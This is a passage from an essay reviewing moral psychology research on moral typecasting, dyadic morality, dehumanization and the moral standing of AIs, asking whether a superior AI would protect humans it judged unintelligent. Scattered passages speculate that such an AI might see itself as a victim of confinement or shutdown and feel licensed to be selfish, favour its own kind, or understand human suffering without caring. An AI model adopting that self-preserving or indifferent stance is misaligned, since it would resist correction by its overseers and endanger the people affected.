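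The participants were also young, with an average age of 22 in one half of the project and 23 in the other. But 86 of the 125 samples came from outside the United States, so the result is not specific to one American campus. Nobody asked the participants whether they would help either victim, or which one they would rather spare. So the replication supports the first step of the hopeful reply for small children, but it does not test the step from perceived pain to protection.

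### A replication without results

The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training, a network that promotes open science, keeps an atlas of replications. It lists only one replication of Gray and Wegner's paper, the study in *Many Labs 2*.

Qinyu Xiao, then a master's student at the University of Hong Kong, planned a much fuller replication in 2020 under the supervision of the psychologist Gilad Feldman. *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect* describes one extension and three studies, in five parts, that would repeat the originals with enough participants to measure the effects reliably. According to Xiao's poster, the project would also cover groups as well as individuals and pool its results in a small meta-analysis. It was to be a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the researchers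 collect any data. The abstract had blanks for the sample size and findings.

Those gaps seem never to have been filled in public. Xiao's *Research* page, which lists finished and ongoing work up to June 2023, has no typecasting study, and neither does the University of Vienna's *Qinyu Xiao* page, whose latest entry dates from October 2024. A registered report would have had a place in a journal whatever the results, so the replication is less likely to have gone unpublished because it failed. Perhaps the project never reached data collection. Xiao and Feldman published replications of other well-known effects in 2021 and may have put their time into those instead.

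The studies of heroes and villains, the pain tablets and the two men with different mental abilities therefore still depend on the original samples. The results for the scraped hands and the second coffee spill are more doubtful and could plausibly disappear in a larger sample, while the gap between Matthew and Chris could shrink considerably and still matter.

### Doctors

If typecasting is right, people should overlook the suffering of those they see as capable helpers. Goranson, Sheeran and colleagues, including Gray, tested this in *Doctors are seen as Godlike* (2020) by studying how Americans see doctors. In the first study, 681 people, selected to resemble the US population, rated the mental capacities of doctors, nurses, patients, God and others. They rated doctors as capable as God of thinking, remembering, planning and self-control, but less capable than other adults of feeling fear,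 pain, embarrassment and hunger.

In the second study, 451 people compared doctors with the average working professional. They thought doctors were better able to ignore physical and mental health problems, and that tiredness and emotion affected doctors' work less. Goranson and colleagues suggest that such beliefs may help explain why the United States lets medical residents work for 24 hours in a row but stops truck drivers after 14 hours.

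The first study improves on the 2009 list of saints and murderers because doctors are ordinary people and the sample was much larger and broader. The second is less convincing as evidence of typecasting, since a surgeon can operate through a migraine and still feel the pain. The same participants thought doctors were more likely than other professionals to feel emotionally exhausted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they see doctors as feeling little.

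Doctors are also a poor test of the hopeful argument, which is about weaker minds. People may think that a brilliant surgeon feels less than an accountant without thinking that a slow-witted man feels more than an accountant does.

Goranson and colleagues also describe a narrower trade-off than the one the hopeful argument depends on. They accept that people can see agency and experience as independent, but suggest that the two trade off in "morally laden contexts", where someone is helping or harming someone else. A mind that thought about humans mainly as a burden or an obstacle might not be in such a context, and could then judge us to be poor thinkers without concluding anything about how much we feel.

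### Men, women and children's guesses

In 2020, the social psychologist Tania Reynolds and colleagues asked whether people typecast whole groups, with men as perpetrators and women as victims. *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm*, which Reynolds co-wrote, describes two of their experiments. In one, people read about a victim whose gender the text did not give, and later tended to remember the victim as a woman. In the other, people watched animated triangles interact, and were more likely to call a triangle female the more it looked like a victim, and male the more it looked like an aggressor. Other participants judged misconduct at work, and thought that female victims felt more pain than male ones.

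Typecasting is one of several possible explanations. The same review points out that men commit most physical violence, so people guessing an attacker's gender will usually be right if they guess male. The review also mentions a study in which people preferred to save a woman's life over a man's, but only up to middle age. If perceived frailty caused this preference, the preference should not disappear as people become frailer.

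All of this concerns harm, but typecasting is supposed to apply to good deeds too. If people see men as agents in general, they should expect men to be the ones who help as well as the ones who harm. Grigoreva and Tasimi tested this in *Children's gendered expectations of moral parties* (2025) with 177 American children aged five to ten. About half heard about a child who pushed, teased or stole from another. The rest heard about a child who helped another up, gave away a toy or said something nice. For each act, they guessed whether a boy or a girl had done it and whether it had happened to a boy or a girl.

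Both boys and girls blamed boys for the bad acts, choosing a boy 72 percent of the time (d = 0.91). For the good acts, girls chose a girl 66 percent of the time. Boys chose a boy 59 percent of the time, but the difference from an even split may be due to chance. So the children seem to have had a low opinion of boys' behaviour rather than a general view of boys as agents.

Their guesses about patients fit typecasting even less well. Girls picked a girl 62 percent of the time and boys picked a boy 57 percent of the time, whether the act was kind or cruel. The children did not think a bad act hurt or upset girls more than boys, although they did think girls felt somewhat better than boys after a kindness.

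The children knew only about the act itself, and may have imagined it being done to them. Still, a tendency to look for patients among one's own kind would be a reason to doubt that a very different mind would see humans as patients.

### Can someone be both?

Arico presents typecasting as the claim that once we see someone as a moral agent, we *cannot* see them as a moral patient. He then argues that the data show neither this exclusivity nor that one perception causes the other. Gray and colleagues do not seem to have replied to him directly, but the original paper contains part of an answer. In their abstract, Gray and Wegner claim "an inverse relation" between the two perceptions and say that people see patients as less capable of good or evil, which allows for seeing someone as both agent and patient to some degree.

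Arico is plainly right about the strict version, in which everyone must be seen as either an agent or a patient. The man in *Many Labs 2* scored 5.41 for responsibility and 4.66 for pain, both above the midpoint of the scale, as were Chris's averages in 2009. People saw an ordinary adult as someone who can both do wrong and get hurt. Gray and Wegner can accept this without giving up the hypothesis, but it weakens the hopeful argument. Under the strict version, a being with too little agency to blame would be a patient by default. If people only tend to see others as one or the other, a being can seem low in both agency and patiency, as a frog does to many people, and losing agency need not earn it sympathy.

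Arico's point about causes is harder to settle. *Many Labs 2* does not help, because participants judged responsibility in one person and pain in another. Gray and Wegner's best evidence is the stories about Michael and Jeffrey, who were supposedly alike except in one respect. Those stories partly answer Arico's complaint that the characters in the studies differed in too many other ways, but the effects were small, and nobody has yet shown that they replicate in a large sample. The results for the child and the man do replicate, but those two characters differ in size, strength, looks and experience of life, so Arico's complaint applies to them in full.

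### A broader theory of harm

Arico also objects that morality involves more than a culprit and a victim. Reading a dead friend's diary strikes many people as wrong, though the friend can no longer be hurt. Defenders of the dyad can appeal to dyadic completion, as does an article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. The diary's reader might imagine the friend's humiliation or think of the family.

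In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Schein and Gray add that people compare a norm-breaking act with their idea of a typical harm. The closer the match, the more firmly they condemn the act, so the theory covers weak examples of wrongs, such as the diary, as well as strong ones, such as a mugging.

*Volkswagen moral psychology*, a post on SPSP's site, asks whether all this is too good to be true. It quotes Gray, Young and Waytz's 2012 claim that "all morality is understood through the lens of harm". The theory risks being circular, because if people always fill in a victim, no example of a victimless wrong could count against it. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how much harm people see separately from how wrong they think the act is, then checking whether the two are correlated.

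By 2018 the theory had become more modest. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray propose that people condemn an act in proportion to how far it violates a norm, how bad it makes them feel, and how much harm they intuitively perceive in it, whether or not the act is objectively harmful. Schein and Gray still reject the idea that people intuitively see some wrongs as harmless, but they accept that people and cultures hold many different values. By making harm one of three factors, they concede a good part of Arico's objection, even if they consider harm especially important.

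If people can wrong someone with a weaker mind without causing pain, by breaking a promise or making that person's decisions for them, then sympathy with the person's pain may do little to prevent such wrongs.

The 2018 version also now defines harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a *vulnerable* patient. Unlike patiency in the 2009 hypothesis, vulnerability has no built-in opposite, so a police officer can have a gun and the power to arrest people and still be vulnerable to being shot.

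### Who looks vulnerable, and to whom

In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026), Womick, Kubin and colleagues, including Gray, argue that people disagree about morality, even if they all condemn harm to the vulnerable, because they start from different "assumptions of vulnerability", meaning beliefs about who is especially open to harm and mistreatment. The research consisted of 12 studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views* (Manne, 2026).

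Most of the studies used four groups of targets. Econlib's review of Gray's book *Outraged* quotes an example of each:

- the environment, such as planet Earth
- the "othered", such as undocumented immigrants
- the powerful, such as state troopers
- the divine, such as God

Dolan (2026) describes the studies in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*. In the main survey, 932 people rated how vulnerable three targets from each of four groups were, and how immoral it was to victimise them. Liberals rated the environment and the othered as more vulnerable than conservatives did, while conservatives rated the powerful and the divine as more vulnerable than liberals did. The same pattern appeared among 1,832 religious Americans, and among 403 people who read only abstract definitions of the four groups, with no mention of immigrants or police.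 When 920 people answered twice, a week apart, their ratings hardly changed.

As Womick told Dolan, people at both political extremes ranked transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and CEOs. The far left saw a larger gap, with CEOs almost invulnerable, while the far right saw the groups as more similar in vulnerability. Manne therefore overstates the difference when she writes that conservatives see all these groups as equally vulnerable.

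People on both the left and the right thought that those with power were harder to hurt, which gives typecasting some support. But the size of the difference depended heavily on who was judging. Gray and Wegner attributed typecasting to the structure of moral acts, which is the same for everyone, so their account does not explain why people on the left saw a CEO as so much harder to hurt than people on the right did.

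These beliefs also predicted moral judgments. In a study of 400 people and six disputed cases, such as students burning an American flag, how vulnerable people thought the target was predicted their condemnation better than their political orientation did. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because saying that detained immigrants are especially open to mistreatment comes close to saying that detaining them is wrong.

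An experiment with 506 people gives better evidence of cause and effect. They read about a rich executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Some first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable, some wrote about how the homeless person might be, and the rest only read the story. Writing about the executive's vulnerability made his refusal seem less immoral, while writing about the homeless person's vulnerability made it seem more immoral. Typecasting predicts the first result, because a culprit who looks more like a patient should attract less blame. But like the 2009 story about the two car thieves, that result does not show the reverse effect, which the hopeful argument depends on.

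Vulnerability in these studies is also different from a capacity to feel. In early tests, participants who saw the American flag as highly vulnerable gave it higher moral status, even though a flag cannot feel. So people can want to protect something without thinking that it suffers. That may be mildly encouraging for beings whose feelings are in doubt, but it means the results cannot show whether low agency by itself makes a being seem to feel more, the question *Many Labs 2* left open.

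Together, the studies suggest that how vulnerable someone seems depends partly on the observer, though people agree on the clearest cases. In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *What Polarization Teaches us About Harm and Human Understanding*, Gray says that everyone condemns kicking a cat or abusing a child, and adds, "The disagreement starts when we ask: Who else is vulnerable?" A superior mind with human instincts might see humans as it would see the child. But we could not count on it, because two Americans with the same instincts and much the same information can disagree about how easily an immigrant or a police officer can be harmed.

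People judged an executive differently after writing about him for a few minutes. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, another of the researchers, told Manne that messages or education stressing a target's vulnerability or invulnerability could meaningfully shift people's judgments. If an artificial mind were equally suggestible, its view of humans would depend a good deal on what it had last read about them.

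An observer can also see itself as the vulnerable one. Gray and Kubin discuss in *Victimhood* how people who see themselves as victims feel licensed to be selfish. An artificial mind that humans had confined or threatened to switch off could make a fair case for seeing itself as a victim.

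## Does low intelligence alone make a being seem worth protecting?

A superior mind would probably look down on humans for reasoning slowly, planning badly and forgetting most of what we read. These are failings of general agency, whereas typecasting concerns moral agency. For example, a shoplifter who failed every exam at school still deserves blame for stealing.

Infants and Matthew, the man with a severe mental disability, seem low in both intelligence and moral responsibility, so people's responses to them don't reveal which one matters. If people seem more sensitive only when they seem less responsible, a low opinion of human intelligence would help us only if it also made us seem less responsible.

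### Cheating a restaurant and booking flights

Gray and Wegner had reason to separate the two kinds of agency, because a sceptic could say their results had nothing to do with morality. People with little influence may simply look weak, and weak people may look easy to hurt. Anyone who hopes typecasting will protect humans should want the sceptic to be right, since we would look weak next to a far more capable AI.

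In Study 4a, 103 people read about Jeffrey and Michael, the two men from the stories about spilled coffee. In one version, Jeffrey gets Michael to join him in leaving a restaurant without paying. In the other, he gets Michael to join him in booking a particular set of flights for a business trip. Each man then trips and scrapes his hands on the pavement. Respondents said who had acted more intentionally and who felt more pain, on the usual seven-point scale, where answers below 4 point to Michael and answers above 4 to Jeffrey. The averages were these:

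| Jeffrey takes the lead in | Who acted more intentionally? | Who feels more pain? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving without paying | 5.51 | 3.47 |
| Booking flights | 5.30 | 4.09 |

Respondents saw Jeffrey as more deliberate than Michael in both stories, by about the same margin. But they thought he felt less pain than Michael only when he had led the cheating, and his taking charge of the flights made no detectable difference. With about fifty respondents per story, the margin of error puts the 4.09 between about 3.7 and 4.5, so the study might have missed a small effect but not one as large as in the restaurant story.

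Gray and Wegner conclude that moral agency drives typecasting and general agency does not. This supports their hypothesis but undercuts the hope people draw from it, that a less intelligent being will seem more worth protecting. If more general agency doesn't make a man seem less sensitive, there is little reason to expect less of it to make him seem more sensitive.

The study is not decisive because, as in the coffee stories, toughness could explain the result. Walking out on a bill takes more nerve than choosing an airline. Michael may also have looked like a victim of Jeffrey's bad influence in the restaurant. The difference between the two stories is barely statistically significant, and neither story tests intelligence, since a man who picks the flights may be bossier or better organised than his colleague without being cleverer.

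### The chief executive and the psychopath

In Study 4b, Michael had more general agency and Jeffrey had more moral agency. Michael was now the chief executive of a large software company and had worked his way up from the mail room. Jeffrey worked in a nursing home but was "secretly a psychopath" who loved hurting people and especially animals.

Thirty people compared the two men on the same scale. They thought Michael was more powerful (1.77), determined (1.70), dominant (2.60) and daring (3.23), while Jeffrey was more capable of evil (5.33). Another 35 people imagined both men out walking one night with a murderer on the loose, and on average guessed that Michael, the chief executive, was more likely to become the victim (2.77).

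Gray and Wegner used this question instead of their usual one about pain because a moral patient, in the most basic sense, is someone who can be on the receiving end of a moral act. However, being a likely victim is not the same as being able to suffer. A man with a gold watch is more likely to be robbed than a man without one, but being hit by the robber doesn't hurt him any more. Respondents could have picked the chief executive because he was rich, or because a sadist seems dangerous to attack. Some may have suspected that Jeffrey was the murderer.

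So Study 4b is weak evidence about patiency. Even taken at face value, it doesn't suggest that being less able makes someone seem more like a patient, because respondents saw the man with more power and determination as the patient.

Gray and Wegner allow that the sceptic may be partly right. They say it would be surprising if judgments of moral agency and patiency were unrelated to judgments of strength and weakness, and that general influence probably contributes to moral agency. This suggests that low ability may lead to sympathy indirectly, because people hold a being less responsible when it seems incapable and therefore see it more as a patient.

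The first step of that route often fails. Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016) point out in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* that people can blame someone who causes harm on impulse, with little planning or self-control. Severe impairment can reduce blame, as it did for Matthew, but ordinary foolishness usually doesn't. To blame us less, a superior mind would have to think humans so limited that we couldn't have known better, which would be odd given how much we have written about right and wrong.

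### Intelligence as a reason for protection

There is also evidence that intelligence increases moral standing. *Experimental Approaches to Moral Standing* (2015), a review of work by psychologists and philosophers, names three main influences on how much moral standing people give a being: its capacity to suffer, its intelligence or autonomy, and its disposition. If people give more standing to more intelligent beings, as one would expect, a being that seems stupid gets less of it, however much it can suffer.

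Philosophers have long disagreed about which capacity gives a being moral standing. The utilitarian tradition of Jeremy Bentham bases it on the ability to suffer, while Immanuel Kant bases it on rationality. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) propose that both traditions grew out of ordinary moral judgment, in which people use experience and agency as independent cues.

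They tested this by asking people about lethal experiments on different creatures. Theriault and Young (2014), in *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology*, summarise the results, which depended a good deal on the creature:

| Subject of the experiment | Did agency count in its favour? | Did experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | No | Yes |
| A newly discovered alien race | Yes | No |
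| A single alien | Yes | Slightly |

Agency in these studies meant something close to intelligence. Khamitov and colleagues describe it as covering language, creativity and a sophisticated culture, with music and poetry. The definition seems to matter, because they also mention earlier work on animals that defined agency as effectiveness in pursuing goals and found that it did not influence judgments of moral standing.

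The alien race result is the most worrying for the hopeful reply, because whether the aliens could feel made no difference. Theriault and Young suggest that experience may matter more when people judge an individual than when they judge a group. A mind deciding what to do about humanity as a whole would be judging a group, and if it judged as these respondents did, it might pay more attention to our intelligence than to our pain.

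Humans would pass that test if a species only needs to have language, music and poetry. But respondents may have been judging whether the aliens were roughly their own equals. An AI that compared us with itself in the same way might find our poetry about as impressive as we find birdsong. Whether humans would pass therefore depends almost entirely on whether the standard is fixed or is a comparison with oneself, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

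It is also unclear why agency should earn a being any protection. Theriault and Young suggest that when a rational being complains of mistreatment, people feel they must put it right or justify themselves, whereas they can overrule a child who complains about having to eat broccoli. They see the same idea in the 1550–51 Valladolid debate over whether Spain could rightfully enslave the native peoples of the Americas. Bartolomé de las Casas defended them by pointing to their civilisations, languages and laws, and his argument did not depend on whether they could suffer.

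Intelligence alone doesn't settle the matter either. In the six studies of *Humans First* (2,217 participants), most people still favoured humans after reading that an animal's mind matched or surpassed a human's. This helps explain why people would save a person before a frog without comparing their minds. It offers little reassurance about an AI, which could favour its own kind in the same way.

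### Robots, toddlers and a chatbot

A larger survey, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), can be used to weigh agency against experience. In it, 975 Americans rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including an adult human, a toddler, an ant, a river, a corporation and a rock. Each person rated the agency and experience of 13 of the 26 from 0 to 100.

The survey's questions about moral patiency covered how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved. These questions measure moral standing more directly than the pain ratings in the 2009 studies, so the survey is more relevant to whether people would protect something.

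Agency and experience both predicted moral patiency. Among the AI systems, ten extra points of agency went with about two extra points of patiency, and ten extra points of experience with about four. For everything else on the list, the same increase in agency went with a little over one extra point, and in experience with about four again. Experience therefore counted for much more, but agency still counted in a being's favour. If low agency in itself attracted protection, agency's weight should have been negative.

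The individual ratings support the same conclusion. Respondents thought Cicero, a program Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, had about as much agency as a toddler. They rated the toddler very high for moral patiency but Cicero well below an ant. Jennie, a robot puppy, had the lowest agency rating of the 14 AIs and the highest patiency rating, but respondents also thought it felt more than any of the others. Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, also had a low agency rating, but respondents thought it felt the least of all and rated it last for patiency.

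The adult human scored highest on all four scales, with 94 for agency, 97 for experience, 94 for moral agency and 95 for moral patiency. On a simple reading of typecasting, the being that people hold most responsible should not also be the one they most want to protect. Defenders of the theory could fairly answer that an average of 95 leaves almost no room for a toddler to score higher, and that respondents weren't judging anyone in the middle of a moral act. Still, respondents did not treat the adult's competence as a reason for less concern.

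Beings with no apparent mind can get concern too. Respondents rated the river very low on both agency and experience but high on moral patiency, perhaps because so many other creatures depend on it. The weights are also only correlations, so someone who already thinks it wrong to kick a robot dog may credit the dog with more of a mind for that reason.

### An assistant that can't switch itself on

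The experiments by Pauketat and colleagues come closer to showing cause and effect. Their 2,702 American participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant that does calculations, solves problems and looks things up. In some versions Corion was autonomous. It could switch itself on, act independently and change its own goals, and it had once stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. In others it could do none of this. The researchers also varied sentience, so some versions of Corion took intense pleasure in a cool breeze and others felt nothing.

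Participants then answered questions about moral consideration, such as whether robots and AIs deserve respect and whether fairness applies to them. In the first experiment, with 254 people, those who had read about an autonomous Corion gave AIs more moral consideration than those who had read about a dependent one, by 0.44 standard deviations on the treatment of AIs and 0.33 on fairness. In the second, with 256 people, sentience had smaller effects, 0.24 on treatment and 0.26 on fairness, and the effect on treatment could be due to chance.

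Helplessness did not increase concern for machines like Corion, since one that needed somebody to switch it on attracted less concern than one that ran itself. But autonomy may have raised concern partly by suggesting that the machine could feel. Participants in the first experiment were not told whether Corion could feel, and those who read that it was autonomous thought it much more sentient, by 1.3 standard deviations.

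The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, dealt with this by stating explicitly whether Corion was autonomous and whether it could feel. People gave Corion the least moral consideration when it had neither quality. They gave it more when it was autonomous but couldn't feel, so they value autonomy somewhat on its own. But when Corion could feel, making it autonomous as well added little or nothing.

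That last result is the most hopeful in this group. It suggests that a being whose feelings are not in doubt seems almost as worth protecting even when an observer thinks it has no will of its own. The same would hold for humans as long as the AI accepted that we feel.

Autonomy also made people feel more threatened by AI in all three experiments that varied it, although the effect was small. Sentience did so in only one of the three experiments that varied it. A weak being might therefore be somewhat safer because it looks harmless, even if no one thinks it feels more than others do.

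The experiments are a limited guide to how an AI would see us. Corion was equally good at its job in every version, so the versions differed in its independence, not its intelligence. The moral questions were also about robots and AIs in general, so a participant could have felt sorry for Corion without it showing in the answers.

### Where a superior mind might place humans

The 45-degree rotation of the 2007 scales allows for both typecasting's trade-off and the seemingly conflicting survey results in which agency and experience each count in a being's favour.

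Of four characters in that survey, the adult is high on both agency and experience, the dead woman is low on both, the infant is high only on experience, and God is high only on agency. Across these four, you can't predict how much a character feels from how much agency it has, because one of the two with high agency feels a great deal and the other hardly anything, and the same is true of the two with low agency. But if you compare only the infant and God, who have roughly the same amount of mind in total, the one with more agency has less experience.

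This kind of trade-off therefore requires the total amount of mind to stay about the same. A superior mind might not see humans that way. It might think we have less mind overall than it does.

Suppose every being gets separate scores from 0 to 10 for experience (E) and agency (A). As before, (E + A)/√2 measures how much mind a being seems to have, and (E − A)/√2 measures what kind.

| | E | A | Amount of mind | Kind of mind |
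|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, as other people see one | 9 | 9 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| Infant | 8 | 1 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Frog | 2 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Human marked down on agency only | 9 | 2 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Human marked down on both | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

If the superior mind rates us lower only on agency, we end up 1.4 points from the infant and 7.1 from the frog. If it also rates us lower on experience, we end up 5.1 points from the infant and 1.4 from the frog. Our agency score is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the observer thinks we feel.

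The weights that Ladak and colleagues found for humans, animals and objects give a rough estimate of how much moral concern falls with agency and experience. On their scales of 0 to 100, cutting an adult's agency from 90 to 20 would go with about 9 points less moral concern, and cutting experience from 90 to 30 would go with another 26 points less. This estimate goes well beyond what the weights can strictly support, since they describe how Americans' ratings vary and nobody in the survey thought an adult human felt so little. But it shows why the hopeful reply depends more on whether an AI thinks unintelligent beings can suffer than on whether it thinks we are unintelligent.

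When people lack information, they tend to infer sentience from autonomy and autonomy from sentience. Participants who read only that Corion was autonomous assumed it felt more, and those who read only that it was sentient assumed it was more autonomous. When Pauketat and colleagues stated both facts, this effect became very small. Similarly, an observer that knew only that humans were poor planners might guess that we feel less too, but it would have less need to guess if it had read our novels and medical records.

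Observers also differ in how much agency and experience they see in others. Theriault and Young describe a repeat of the 2007 survey that included personality questionnaires. People with more autistic traits saw less agency in the characters, while people with more psychopathic traits saw less experience. Understanding another mind also doesn't guarantee concern for it. Theriault and Young cite studies in which psychopaths did well on tests of inferring others' thoughts, yet showed unusually weak bodily reactions to pictures of people in distress. A superior mind could similarly understand how much we feel, and so rate us close to the infant, without caring about our feelings.

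## When does being judged low in agency cost a person moral standing?

In the surveys about animals and machines, low agency reduced people's concern only a little, but research on dehumanization suggests that it can reduce concern more when people judge one another. *Dehumanization* (Haslam, 2006) describes two ways of seeing others as less than human. One is to deny them the qualities that separate humans from animals, such as reason, self-restraint and refinement, and so see them as animals. The other is to deny them the qualities that make up human nature, such as warmth and emotion, and so see them as objects or machines.

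Seeing someone as a beast in this sense is close to seeing them as low in agency. Under moral typecasting, we would expect such a person to gain some sympathy, but a dehumanization researcher would expect them to lose protection.

Some evidence suggests that people judged low in agency at least escape some blame. Bastian, Laham and colleagues (2011), in *Blaming, praising, and protecting our humanity*, report two studies in which subtle differences in how human someone seemed affected whether people blamed them, praised them, or thought them worthy of moral concern and rehabilitation. Different human qualities went with different judgments. Blame depended more on whether the person seemed rational than on whether they seemed warm, according to a summary by Khamitov and colleagues. So people who are seen as unable to reason may be blamed less, but they can still lose protection.

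### The mugger, the shop worker and the volunteer

Khamitov and colleagues tested the two approaches against each other in six experiments with 542 Americans recruited online. They focused on people who do harm, because the predictions differ most there. If harming others makes someone look like an agent, a mugger should seem to have more agency than an ordinary man and about as much as a saint. If people dehumanize wrongdoers, the mugger should seem to have less agency than an ordinary man.

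In Study 1, 60 people read about a man named John. In one version he spends his nights mugging people, often leaving them injured, and cheats on his girlfriend. In another he works in retail. In the third he spends his nights providing food and shelter, and is loyal to his girlfriend.

Participants rated John on the seven agency items from the 2007 mind survey, then answered five questions about his moral standing: how wrong it would be to harm him or steal from him, how much he deserved compassion and fairness, how much he deserved protection from harm, and how important it would be to protect him if he were in danger.

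Later studies used the same scales with other characters. In Study 2b, David is a vegetarian who either volunteers at an animal shelter and annoys his friends, sells perfume and amuses them, or amuses them but secretly puts very hot sauce in other people's hamburgers. Study 3 was about a cigarette company, and Study 4 was about a man who either teaches, defrauds his family and friends, or tries to hijack a bus with a knife. All ratings in the table are out of seven.

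| Study | Character | Harmfulness | Agency | Moral standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Volunteer | 1.88 | 5.95 | 6.12 |
| 1 | Shop worker | 3.33 | 5.06 | 5.89 |
| 1 | Mugger | 5.99 | 3.35 | 4.02 |
| 2b | Annoying volunteer | 2.79 | 5.29 | 6.06 |
| 2b | Witty perfume seller | 2.39 | 5.65 | 6.03 |
| 2b | Witty burger-spiker | 5.65 | 4.44 | 4.46 |
| 3 | Maker of less harmful cigarettes | 3.59 | 4.79 | 4.81 |
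| 3 | Maker of ordinary cigarettes | 4.07 | 4.19 | 4.96 |
| 3 | Maker of more harmful cigarettes | 5.26 | 4.03 | 4.07 |
| 4 | Teacher | 2.27 | 5.86 | 6.33 |
| 4 | Fraudster | 5.26 | 4.14 | 4.13 |
| 4 | Bus hijacker | 6.41 | 3.60 | 3.94 |

In every study, the most harmful character got the lowest ratings for both agency and moral standing. The gaps were often large. For example, the mugger scored 1.7 points lower than the shop worker on agency and almost 1.9 points lower on moral standing.

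The fraudster's rating is the oddest. People rated his agency 1.7 points below the teacher's, even though he had deceived six clients over more than two years, which surely takes planning, memory and some self-control. Perhaps people were reluctant to credit a bad man with anything good.

Khamitov and colleagues tried to rule this out in Study 2a. John was now a Miami taxi driver who, depending on the version, spent his evenings torturing stray cats and dogs, delivering meals to the needy, or playing the guitar. The torturer still got lower agency ratings than the other two after a statistical adjustment for how much people liked him, but the adjustment removed the difference in moral standing. Harmfulness and likeability had a correlation of −0.90, so the analysis could hardly separate people's objection to what John did from their dislike of him.

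Study 2b better separates harmfulness from likeability, though its attempt to make a harmful man likeable only partly worked. People liked the annoying volunteer more than the witty man who spiked burgers. Still, when the researchers used both ratings to predict agency, only harmfulness predicted it.

Research on robots has produced similar results. *Humanness Is Not Always Positive* (Rodríguez-Gómez, Delgado and colleagues, 2021) describes three experiments by Swiderska and Küster in which people credited malevolent robots with fewer mental capacities than benevolent or neutral ones. Rodríguez-Gómez and colleagues' own studies suggest that petty misbehaviour may not have this effect, since people associated acts such as littering more readily with humans than with animals. But that association may only reflect the fact that animals don't litter or park in disabled bays, and a typically human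 act can still lower people's opinion of whoever does it.

### Poor reasoning or a wish to punish

People might see less agency in a wrongdoer for two obvious reasons. They might infer it from the crime, assuming that a sensible, self-controlled person wouldn't have done it. Or they might want to see him punished and find that easier if he seems less human.

Study 5 tested both explanations with 114 people. John was again a mugger, who either needed money for food or did it for fun, and his victim was either another gang member or the participant's mother. As expected, people wanted more revenge when John had mugged their mother (an average of 5.33 out of seven) than when he had mugged the gang member (3.34).

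The mugger who did it for fun got lower agency ratings than the hungry one, 3.26 against 3.79. The choice of victim made no detectable difference to agency, so the results favour inference over a wish to punish as the explanation. But people who read that the victim was their mother saw John as less human on a broader measure that included seeming cold like a robot or unrestrained like an animal. Khamitov and colleagues suggest that the wish to punish may both lower and raise judgments of agency. Someone who wants a man punished may prefer to think of him as a brute, but also needs to believe that he knew what he was doing.

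The choice of victim also affected John's moral standing more than his motive did. His standing was 1.22 points lower when he had mugged the participant's mother, and 0.83 points lower when he had mugged for fun. People can therefore give someone much less protection without changing their minds about how well he thinks.

### What the mediation analysis can show

Khamitov and colleagues conclude that harmful people lose moral standing partly *because* they seem to lack agency. They base this on mediation analysis, a technique that divides an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that does not:

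total effect = a × b + direct effect

In Study 1, *a* is how much ratings of agency change from one version of John to the next. The other factor, *b*, is how much higher people rate his standing for each extra point of agency, among those who read the same version. Moving one step from volunteer to shop worker to mugger lowered his rated standing by about 1.11 points. Changes in rated agency accounted for 0.48 of that drop, and the remaining 0.63 was separate from agency.

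The share that went through agency varied a lot between studies. It was about four fifths for the taxi driver and about a fifth for the vegetarian and the cigarette company.

The researchers assigned the stories at random, so they can be confident that making John more harmful lowered ratings of his agency. They can be less confident about *b*, because they did not randomly vary how much agency participants saw in the same John. A participant who found the mugger especially revolting may have rated him lower on both agency and moral standing. Another may have decided that he deserved no protection and then rated his agency low to match. Either would produce the same numbers as a loss of standing caused by low agency.

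Testing this requires changing the intermediate variable directly, and Study 5 comes closest by varying how rational the mugging was. But a man who robs to eat is also in need, which gives people a reason to feel sorry for him unrelated to his reasoning. Participants also thought the hungry mugger slightly less harmful (6.16 against 6.55). They saw little reason in his conduct, rating its rationality at only 2.07 out of seven, compared with 1.45 for mugging for fun.

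A supplementary analysis weakens the conclusion further. Once Khamitov and colleagues added people's ratings of how much John could feel, perceived agency explained almost none of his loss of moral standing. Only the broader measure of how human he seemed still explained part of it. The safest reading is that harmful people lose both perceived agency and moral standing, and that the first loss may or may not contribute to the second.

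### Two ways of measuring agency

Gray and Wegner measured moral agency by responsibility, intention, blame and praise. Khamitov and colleagues, who asked about reason, planning and self-control instead, object that blame may result from seeing agency in someone and is a poor measure of agency itself.

A mugger can easily score high in agency when it is measured by responsibility and low when it is measured by self-control and foresight, because most people would hold him fully responsible for the mugging and also think him rash and short-sighted. Khamitov and colleagues did not ask how much blame John deserved, so their results don't contradict the narrower claim that people who do harm seem more responsible and less sensitive to pain.

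These findings do contradict Gray's broader claim that people who do good or evil seem higher in agency. Gray and Wegner had earlier linked moral agency to the agency dimension of the mind survey. In Study 1, the volunteer did seem higher in agency, but in Study 2b, participants did not rate the annoying volunteer higher in agency than the perfume seller. Khamitov and colleagues suggest that typecasting might apply only to benefactors, or only to agency in the sense of intention and blame.

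A defender of typecasting might reply that the agency scale was unfair to the mugger because it includes his ability to tell right from wrong, restrain himself and understand how others feel, and a mugging is evidence about all three. When the researchers analysed the answers in Study 4, those three items did group with the measures of humanness, while planning, thought and memory grouped separately.

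But the three moral items could hardly explain the whole gap in Study 1. If ratings on the other four items had stayed the same, the moral items would each have had to fall four points, from around 5 to the bottom of the scale. People must have rated the mugger lower on ordinary thinking as well.
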